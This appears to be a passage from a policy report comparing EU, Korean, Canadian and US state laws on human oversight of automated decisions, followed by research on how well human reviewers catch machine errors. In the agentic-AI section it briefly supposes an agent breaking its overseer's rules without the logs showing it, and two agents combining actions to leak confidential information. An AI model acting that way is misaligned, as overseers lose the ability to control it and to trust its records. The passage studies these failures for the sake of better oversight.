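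These standards will have great practical influence, but outsiders have trouble following how the standards bodies write them. In late November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

The European Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The draft is not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. In the meantime, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers providers some help with Article 14.

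### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the standards and national authorities were not ready. This part of the Commission's simplification package has been in force since 27 July 2026, whereas the change to Article 22 is still a proposal. The duties will now apply to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that the date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

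Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold after that date. If the provider lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can sell the same version to the supermarket chain in 2029, and neither company will have duties under Articles 14 and 26. Software rarely stays unchanged for two years, so the effect of the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

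The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. The AI Act therefore gives a rejected applicant no right to expect a competent overseer until December 2027. Bauer writes that until then, if anything determines whether human backup is real, it will be contracts. This overlooks Article 22 of the GDPR, which already lets applicants challenge a sham review.

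### Agents that take many steps

Article 14 fits software that produces one score for a person to accept or reject, but AI agents pursue a goal through a long series of actions, most of them trivial. Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its scoring software with an agent that reads applications, emails questions to candidates, books interviews and sends rejections. If the agent took six steps for each of 3,000 applicants, it would take 18,000 in total. A recruiter who spent ten seconds approving each step would need 50 hours, and the chain would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

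Checking the results once a month takes less work but may come too late. The agent might offer interviews only in the mornings, so that applicants who work nights drop out. No single email would look wrong, and the jobs would be filled by the time the pattern showed up in the figures. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that this dilemma is structural, because intervening in each action defeats the purpose of the agent, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent some harms.

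A person who approves each step can also miss violations that arise from a combination of steps. Janssen gives the example of a firm with two agents, one allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and the other allowed to send messages to the trading desk. If information from the documents reaches the traders, the firm has a serious problem, but a person who approved each action separately would have had no reason to object to either.

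Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the oversight before the agent acts. The person responsible writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values, which also states when the agent must hand a case to a human. The recruiter might forbid the agent to penalise gaps in employment, require it to offer evening interviews, and tell it to refer any application that mentions illness. Afterwards the recruiter inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda. The recruiter remains answerable for the outcome even when not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

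The paper sorts the ways the proposal can fail into four kinds. The recruiter may not think of evening interviews (specification), the system may turn a rule into something the recruiter did not mean (translation), the agent may break the rule (compliance), or the logs may not show that it did (inspection). Specification failures seem the hardest to fix, because advance rules work best against problems that somebody has foreseen.

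It is also uncertain whether the proposal would satisfy Article 14. Baum and colleagues think it arguably would, and the article allows measures to vary with a system's autonomy. But overseers must also be able to override the output in any particular situation, and Baum and Laux accept that a person who only sets limits in advance cannot change an individual decision. The agenda would therefore need good rules for handing over cases and a delay before rejections take effect. With both, it looks like a workable reading of the law, though no court has considered it.

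Legislators have not addressed how Article 14 applies to agentic AI. The Omnibus left the article unchanged and mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The draft guidelines could bring many agents under the high-risk rules. Hogan Lovells warns that a general-purpose agent could fall under them if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

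### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the EU's approach but is much less detailed. Article 34 requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan assessment, to ensure that people manage and supervise it. They must also manage risks, prepare to explain results where technically feasible, and keep records of what they did. The article does not list what human overseers must be able to do, as the EU's act does with its five abilities.

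The Korean duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. An employer that buys a hiring tool for its own use appears to be a "user" under the Korean Act's definitions, so it would have no duty to appoint a competent overseer like the one in Article 26 of the EU AI Act. The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and a business that neglects supervision can be fined only after it ignores an official order to fix the problem. In the EU, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

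Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private companies. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels, according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

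For the decisions that matter most, the directive thus requires a person to decide, whereas the EU AI Act usually requires only that a person be able to override or stop the system. This makes it clearer to officials when a person must decide. The weak point is that the department that wants to automate a decision also fills in the questionnaire used to classify it. The department must publish the results, so outsiders can at least object if they think it has rated the impact too low.

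## Laws that require a person's own judgment

Some American laws require a person to form their own view of a case. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not, though it requires that a person be able to step in. Khan, who tracks bills on technology and work, sorts the American provisions into four kinds: simple human review, worker in command, extra weight for the worker's own evaluation, and tasks that employers must leave to people.

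The least demanding requirement is simple review. A 2025 Virginia law prevents AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement", but an official who glances at a recommendation to refuse parole could argue that the glance was involvement. A Kentucky law, also from 2025, requires review of public-sector decisions depending on the risk or use. Weaker versions only require companies to report whether a person took part.

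Worker-in-command provisions give the person power over the system, often in the words "reject, modify, and override". The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would let health workers depart from a clinical recommendation when they judge that doing so is best for the patient. California's bill SB 1011 would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have stopped companies from setting performance targets that push workers to accept the model's recommendations. That deleted passage may have mattered more than what remained, because a control-room operator can be free to override the model and still lose part of a bonus each time.

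Unlike a right to override, provisions that give extra weight to the worker's own evaluation oblige someone to look at the case, because they call for evidence that the software did not supply. Washington's SB 5956, a 2026 bill, would stop schools from disciplining pupils on the basis of predictions or scores unless someone has independently investigated and considered the context. California's SB 947 applies the same idea to employment.

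Colorado's new law has a similar effect without requiring employers to put a person in charge of the original decision. It gives them a strong reason to do so, because a person's independent work on the case is the main evidence that the software did not influence the result.

### Colorado's presumption about scores

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 in May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 law that never took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers technology that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone concerning education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

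The main limit on Colorado's law is that the software's output must "materially influence" the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law does not exempt small firms or non-profits. Its test is how much the software contributed to the decision, whereas the test in Article 22 of the GDPR is how much the person did. A company can therefore have a real human decision-maker and still fall under Colorado's law.

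Influence is hard to prove, since it happens in the decision-maker's head. Colorado's Attorney General therefore adopted a presumption on 19 November 2026, as part of the rules that implement the law. Under the adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an output is presumed to have influenced a hiring decision if it gives "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The rules were still not final on 3 December, according to Staney.

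An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. That person should have carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the output, and should have had the authority, the subject expertise and the time reasonably necessary to do it. It also helps if the employer's decision went against the output. Except for that last item, the list closely matches the usual definition of meaningful review. It also includes time, which Article 26 of the EU AI Act leaves out.

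In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. Colorado still presumes that the score mattered, but the manager can probably rebut this by producing evidence of the review. A manager who just hires the first name on a ranked list has no such evidence.

Business groups disliked the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the October draft. Under that draft, the presumption arose when the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argued that this test treated correlation as causation. A skilled recruiter and an accurate program will often agree, so the presumption would apply more often as both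 improved.

This describes the October draft fairly, but it is a weaker argument for scrapping the presumption. When a recruiter and a program agree, both may have been right or the recruiter may have copied the program, and only the employer, not the rejected applicant, has the evidence to show which. A recruiter who reached the same answer independently should be able to show some record of the work, such as interview notes.

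The wording Staney quotes from the adopted text does not mention consistency with the outcome, a phrase the Chamber had asked to have removed. Without that phrase, however, the presumption applies even to an employer who rejected the software's advice, although the disagreement counts as evidence in the employer's favour.

Few employers have kept this kind of evidence. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, writes of recruiters: "We tracked how fast. We never tracked how." The act requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years, so a recruiter's memory of having worked carefully will be of little use in 2029.

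A more serious weakness is that the employer is the first to apply the presumption. Like the British employers the ICO interviewed, a Colorado employer may wrongly conclude that its recruiters decide for themselves, and so send applicants none of the notices the law requires. Applicants may then never learn that a score existed, and only an investigation by the Attorney General would reveal the mistake.

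### Review on request

If the software influenced an adverse decision, Colorado gives the person a right to human review. The employer has 30 days from the decision to explain in plain language what role the software played. According to Staney, a person who asks for more information should get it within 15 days. The employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

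The reviewer needs training and the authority to change the result. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* also required the reviewer, whenever feasible, to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It barred upper management from steering the reviewer and required the employer to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Crenshaw complained that the October version still went beyond the statute.

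Under the adopted rules, which Staney quotes, AI "may not assist" in the review. Otherwise, an employer could answer a complaint about one program by asking another and having a person pass the reply along. But the ban may be hard to apply. The act's definition of automated decision-making technology includes output that only assists a judgment about someone, so using a program to summarise an applicant's file for the reviewer might break the rule. Without such a summary, a reviewer could miss something in a 300-page medical record.

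The August draft also required the reviewer to decide what to review. In one of its examples, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations of the rental agreement, but the tenant has proof that an investigation cleared them. The reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence, because the software never had that information and checking it would achieve nothing.

In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer confirms only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. Nobody has considered whether the customer might repay, so this "meaningful human review" only checks the software, though that seems sensible for a store card.

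The right to review exists only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven factors for applying this phrase, including how serious and reversible the harm was, the employer's size, the availability of qualified reviewers and the marginal cost of the review. The word "marginal" could matter a great deal, because one more review might take a supermarket chain's recruiter half an hour, while 2,800 reviews would be a serious expense.

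Under the same draft, the company had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. The draft treated the loss of a home as such a denial. A rejected job applicant would have had more trouble meeting this standard, since there are usually other jobs.

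Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and a breach is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. That statute allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected consumer counts as a separate violation. In theory, a chain that ignored its duties to 2,800 rejected applicants could owe $56 million.

In practice, the chain would probably pay nothing for a first mistake that it corrected. Until 2030, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed. The Attorney General's office has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, though Crenshaw points out that the promise is not binding. A court has suspended all enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

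### Corroboration under California's SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier bill on automated employment decisions in 2025. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. As Khan described the bill in August, employers may use algorithmic recommendations only to assist their decisions about workers.

The law forbids a manager from dismissing someone solely on the software's recommendation. A manager may rely primarily on the recommendation, meaning that it is the main basis for the dismissal but other factors also count. In that case, a person must first corroborate the recommendation with separate evidence.

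It can be hard to decide whether a manager has relied primarily on software. Suppose the warehouse software recommends dismissing the packer for absences, and the manager checks the attendance log before signing. The manager will say that checking the log means they didn't rely solely on the software. But the software based its recommendation on the same log, so the manager has consulted no independent source. If the log doesn't show that the packer was in hospital, the manager and the software will both be wrong for the same reason.

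Corroboration should therefore mean evidence from a source other than the software. Manager evaluations and witness interviews can qualify, but don't always. An evaluation that a supervisor wrote while looking at the software's dashboard, for example, is hardly independent. An interview with the shift leader who covered for the packer would be better, and the packer's own account would be better still.

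An employer has an incentive to describe the software as one factor among several, because the duty to corroborate applies only to employers that rely on the software solely or primarily. Lawyers will probably argue over what "primarily" means. A court could look at how often managers depart from the recommendations, as the CJEU did with credit scores, or require the employer to show what else the manager considered. Colorado's presumption is clearer because it starts from the fact that someone saw the score.

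A reviewer who has to corroborate the software's recommendation will look for evidence that supports it, and people who look for supporting evidence tend to find it. Almost any worker's file contains a late arrival or a lukewarm evaluation that could serve as support. The duty to corroborate will protect workers best if reviewers also record the evidence against the recommendation and explain why it did not persuade them.

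### California's privacy rules

California's privacy agency has separate rules on automated decisions, and their main duties also begin on 1 January 2027. The rules are closer to Article 22 of the GDPR than Colorado's law is. They apply when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which Zweifel-Keegan says means making a significant decision without human involvement. Covered decisions include hiring, dismissal, housing, lending, education and health care.

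The rules define human involvement by a three-part test. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules do not apply to a company that meets all three parts. A reviewer who presses "confirm" without reading anything fails the test, as does one who analyses the output carefully but whose boss never allows a change.

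The privacy test does not mention time, unlike Colorado's list, and does not require the reviewer to find new evidence, unlike SB 947. A manager who thoughtfully reads the score and the file behind it could pass the privacy test but not meet SB 947's requirement for corroboration.

The rules cover only businesses that have annual revenue of at least about $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. According to National Law Review, ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and spellcheckers do not count unless they replace human decision-making.

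A business that falls under the rules must tell people about the technology beforehand. It must also either let them opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a human who can overturn it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025), the business has to designate a reviewer who can analyse the output and knows how to interpret it. Many businesses will presumably prefer to offer the appeal, because an opt-out means running a second process for everyone who asks, whereas an appeal is needed only for people who get an unfavourable decision and contest it.

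Employers need not offer the opt-out or the appeal in hiring if they use the technology solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many sellers of hiring software would say their products fit this description.

### A dismissal and a job rejection

Suppose the packer works in a California warehouse in August 2027, and the company is large enough for the privacy rules to apply. The software recommends dismissal, and a manager approves it after fifteen seconds. The dismissal is unlawful under SB 947 because the manager had no basis for it other than the recommendation. The approval also fails the privacy agency's test for human involvement, so the company owed the packer a notice beforehand and either an opt-out or an appeal.

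Now suppose the manager spends the afternoon reading last year's evaluation, interviewing the shift leader and asking the packer about the absences. The packer produces a letter from the hospital, and the shift leader says the packer's work is fine. Nothing corroborates the recommendation, so the packer should keep the job. If the shift leader had instead described three unexplained walkouts and the packer had no answer, the company could have gone ahead with the dismissal. The privacy rules would not have applied either, because the manager would really have made the decision herself.

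Colorado's act would not prohibit a dismissal that the manager approved in fifteen seconds, so the packer would be out of work at once. But because the manager did no more than see the recommendation and approve it, the company could not rebut the presumption. It would have to explain the software's role within 30 days and, if the packer asked, have a person review the decision to the extent commercially reasonable.

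In the supermarket chain example, now set in Denver, 3,000 people apply for 40 jobs and the packer again misses the shortlist. A recruiter scrolls through the names and scores of the 2,800 people not on it, clicks "reject all" and signs the form.

The signature does not help the chain, because the recruiter saw the scores and considered nothing else, so Colorado presumes that the scores influenced the rejections. The chain would be no better off if the recruiter had never opened the list, because the software would then have rejected the packer without anyone's involvement. According to the law firm summary in Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the August draft presumed influence where an output narrowed the set of options, as a shortlist does.

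If the chain rejects the packer on 1 March, it has until 31 March to send the explanation. If the packer asks for a review that day, the chain must confirm the request by 10 April and finish the review by 15 May. The reviewer may read the packer's application and conclude that the software penalised a badly formatted CV. But the chain has probably filled all 40 jobs by then, and the right to reconsideration doesn't require it to create another. Shorter deadlines or a duty to hold a place open would help, though employers would resist both.

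The chain can avoid all this for any applicant whom a recruiter properly considers. If the recruiter has time to read the packer's application and call the last employer, does so, and is free to shortlist the packer, the chain can rebut the presumption, and the packer has no right to an explanation or a second look under this law. But doing this for all 3,000 applicants would sacrifice most of the speed for which the chain bought the software. The chain is more likely to accept that the law covers the first sift and reserve careful human judgment for the shortlist.

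California's privacy rules would give the same applicant less protection. The chain would not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the software only assesses ability to do the job, works properly and does not unlawfully discriminate.

### Health insurance denials

In health care, legislators have often gone further and specified who must make a decision, most commonly a decision to deny cover. Texas's SB 815, enacted in 2025, bars the reviewers who assess claims for insurers from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". They may still use such systems for administrative support and to detect fraud.

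California and Washington allow the software a larger role. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer may use AI to help assess whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a physician or another suitably qualified health professional may deny, delay or change the treatment on that ground. The software must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Washington's SB 5395 makes algorithmic denials subject to a physician's review. Colorado has also passed a law on the subject, HB 26-1139, which National Law Review reports will take effect on 1 January 2027.

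Suppose an insurer's software flags a request for a knee operation as unnecessary and sends it to a doctor, who agrees. This is the expected procedure in California and Washington, provided the doctor really decides. In Texas the denial could break the law, because the software's flag may have played a part in it. To be safe, a Texas insurer would send the doctor the medical file without the flag. The doctor would then have no recommendation to follow, so automation bias couldn't affect the decision.

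These rules mostly don't apply to approvals, so software can approve the knee operation in a second, while a denial has to wait for a doctor. This division is sensible because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, but a mistaken denial may leave someone unable to walk. It also gives insurers a financial reason to approve straightforward claims, since every denial takes up a doctor's time.

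Licensed doctors may still fail to consider each case carefully, however. Licensed doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly signed denials in batches. The effect of Washington's physician review requirement therefore depends on what a court or regulator accepts as a review. The Texas ban does not depend on the meaning of "review", but inspectors will still need to find out whether an automated recommendation reached the doctor.

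### Therapy and nursing

Several states have reserved therapy itself for humans. Rhode Island's S 2197, which Khan lists among the laws enacted in 2026, prevents AI from replacing therapeutic functions but allows it to support mental health care. A similar Illinois law, passed in 2025, allows licensed professionals to use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes but not to let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Colorado's restrictions on AI in psychotherapy, HB 26-1195, took effect on 12 August 2026.

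The most detailed nursing proposal that Khan describes is Illinois's SB 3702, a bill that would list tasks AI may not perform, including nursing assessments, care plans, triage, and decisions to admit, discharge or transfer a patient. Oregon has already enacted a much narrower rule, which bars nonhumans from using the title of nurse. A hospital there could still give a nurse's tasks to a program with a different title, unless other rules on nursing practice prevented it.

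Reserving a task for a person avoids some of the problems with having a person review a machine's work. A nurse who assesses a patient from the start has no machine's answer to approve, and keeps the skill by using it. Breaches are also easier to identify when a law names a task, such as triage, than when it requires "meaningful oversight", because an inspector can ask who carried out the task.

The boundary is less clear when AI supports the person who performs the task. If a program drafts a care plan and the nurse changes two words, it is debatable whether the nurse wrote it. Applying a law that permits AI support but reserves the task for a person then depends, as with Colorado's law, on how much independent work the person did.

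A task reserved for people stays reserved until the legislature changes the law, even if software becomes better at it. The rule can also hurt people who have no access to the human alternative. A law that keeps therapists in charge benefits someone who can see one next week, but someone on a six-month waiting list may lose the only help available that night. The benefit of these laws therefore depends partly on whether the state has enough therapists.

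## How well people catch a machine's errors

Every law that requires a human reviewer in order to prevent mistakes assumes that the reviewer will improve the decisions. Researchers have tested this assumption on judges, radiologists, recruiters, bankers and law students. People who work with a machine usually do better than people alone. But in studies that also tested the machine alone, the pair did worse on average than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better.

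### Errors caught and correct results overturned

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires both the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches and the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Either number can mislead by itself. For example, a reviewer who rejects every output catches every error but also overturns every correct one.

Few studies report both how often people disagree with a machine's errors and how often they disagree with its correct outputs. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both for a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among the system's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs.

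Suppose the warehouse company's managers were exactly this accurate and reversed every recommendation they disagreed with. If the software recommended 1,000 dismissals, of which 50 were mistaken, the managers would reverse 22 of the mistaken ones but also 95 of the 950 justified ones, so wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 123. If 300 were mistaken, they would reverse 132 of those and 70 justified ones, and wrong decisions would fall from 300 to 238.

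Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of errors caught and f is the share of correct results overturned. With the experts' figures, review helps only if the machine is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Michigan's MIDAS system was wrong in 93% of its automated fraud findings, far above that level, so even a mediocre reviewer would have been a great improvement.

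The formula gives equal weight to both kinds of error, but legislators may consider one worse than the other. A state might be willing to make a company keep 95 workers it had grounds to dismiss to save 22 from unfair dismissal. The health insurance laws that require a doctor's involvement only for denials reflect a similar preference.

People caught a smaller share of errors in a study of real laboratory work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that AI agents ran with a person. The person detected 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Spotting these errors often took scientific judgment. In one case the person noticed that the measurements had shifted towards one type of structure in the sample, and the agents then found and corrected a bias in how they were collecting data.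 The agents found many other errors by reading code and logs, so a reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful if they are ones the machine tends to miss.

### Why reviewers miss errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice and concluded that the vast majority of that research shows people cannot reliably do what the policies ask.

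Much of that research concerns automation bias, which takes two forms. People may fail to act because the system didn't alert them, as when a recruiter never opens the packer's application because the software left it off the shortlist. Or they may follow the system despite contrary evidence, as when a manager who has the hospital's letter still signs the packer's dismissal. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. The EU AI Act's two-person check addresses this danger, but a second officer who sees the same match may trust it for the same reason.

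Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output. Some studies in Green's survey found that explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Others found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its mistakes. These findings are a problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which relies on overseers who understand the system and can interpret its output.

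More recent work has found the same weakness with newer AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that researchers passed to people because a model had low confidence in its answers. Some participants saw the model's top two answers, which raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. Where the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing the answers therefore helped people least when the model needed correcting, which was on 76 of the 122 questions.

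A recommendation can also change a decision without giving the decision-maker any new information about the case. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.

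### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail courts also provide some of the best evidence on overrides. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, a points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention, but the judge could disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of all cases, and in more than half of the cases where the tool advised detention.

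Comparing the judges with the tool is hard because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct. The economists therefore held the release rate constant. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the tool had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 80 would be people the judge had detained, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The economists could use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

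The study found that judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of its average. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the measures the tool used. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

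This is a problem for legal tests that treat disagreement with the software as a sign of real review. Colorado counts it in the employer's favour when a decision goes against the software's output. Green found European and British guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. A count of overrides can expose a manager who never looks at the file, but it would have been much the same for the good and bad judges in this city.

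The law in this city told the judges to consider only misconduct, so their decisions can be assessed on that alone. This makes the study an unusually clean test, though the result may not carry over to decisions to dismiss an employee, where a manager can properly weigh several things. The judges also had little chance to learn anything new, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant a question.

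*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's advice to detain defendants. Misconduct changed little, so public pressure did not make the judges better at using the tool.

### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists do better. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past cases. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five senior chest radiologists set the standard for a correct answer.

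The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Giving them its predictions moved their estimates towards those predictions but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong, and these losses cancelled out the gains.

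The study traces this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias, and they treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came partly from the same image. If a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI flags the same shadow, the radiologist counts what is largely one piece of evidence twice. The warehouse manager who checks the software's recommendation against the attendance log it was based on makes the same error.

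The clinical history did help, bringing the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the standard. The AI had not been given the history, so the radiologists had information the AI lacked, but they were bad at combining it with the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and only rarely to a radiologist who does.

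Under many human-in-the-loop laws, a professional looks at the machine's answer and then decides, which is the arrangement this study recommends least. The Texas ban on automated denials comes closer to the study's advice because it encourages insurers not to show the doctor the software's flag. However, the experiment used a specialised image classifier from 2019, and doctors may learn to use such tools better with practice.

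### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Overall accuracy may not show who is harmed by the errors, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers stop a system that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

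About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic one led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

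But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and report no automation bias. The professionals lost most of the benefit of the advice, yet their choices still picked up some of the AI's discriminatory bias. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, although it was trained on the same applicants it graded, so it probably looked more reliable than it would in a real company.

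The trade publication HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Their choices reflected the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little besides the recommendation to separate those four. A biased ranking may do the most damage when an employer has many applicants who are about equally qualified.

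### The experiments taken together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did worse in tasks that involved making a decision, but better in tasks that involved creating something. The researchers found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which left open the possibility that the problem was going away.

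Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their 2024 review by using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit that makes results from different tasks comparable. But they still did worse than the better of the two alone, person or AI, by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 review. The margin of error on the new figure runs from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the earlier figure, so it is not good evidence that the gap has grown.

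Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update included a test of the AI alone. Most research therefore measures how much AI improves people's decisions, but a legislator who requires a human reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer improves on the AI alone. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The AI agents that read the papers may also have made undetected mistakes, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

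### Where people improve on the machine

The 2024 review also found that when people were better at the task than the AI, the pair did better than either alone. The top tenth of the bail judges fit this pattern. Green mentions another example, an evaluation which found that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse.

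People can also help a stronger machine. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o alone answered 71% of the questions correctly, more than the average person, but people working with it did better still. Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% alone, and people did better with its help than without it. The participants were contributing something of their own, since the final answers did not simply track the AI's. However, they were working jointly with the AI, whereas a manager who reviews a dismissal usually sees only a finished recommendation.

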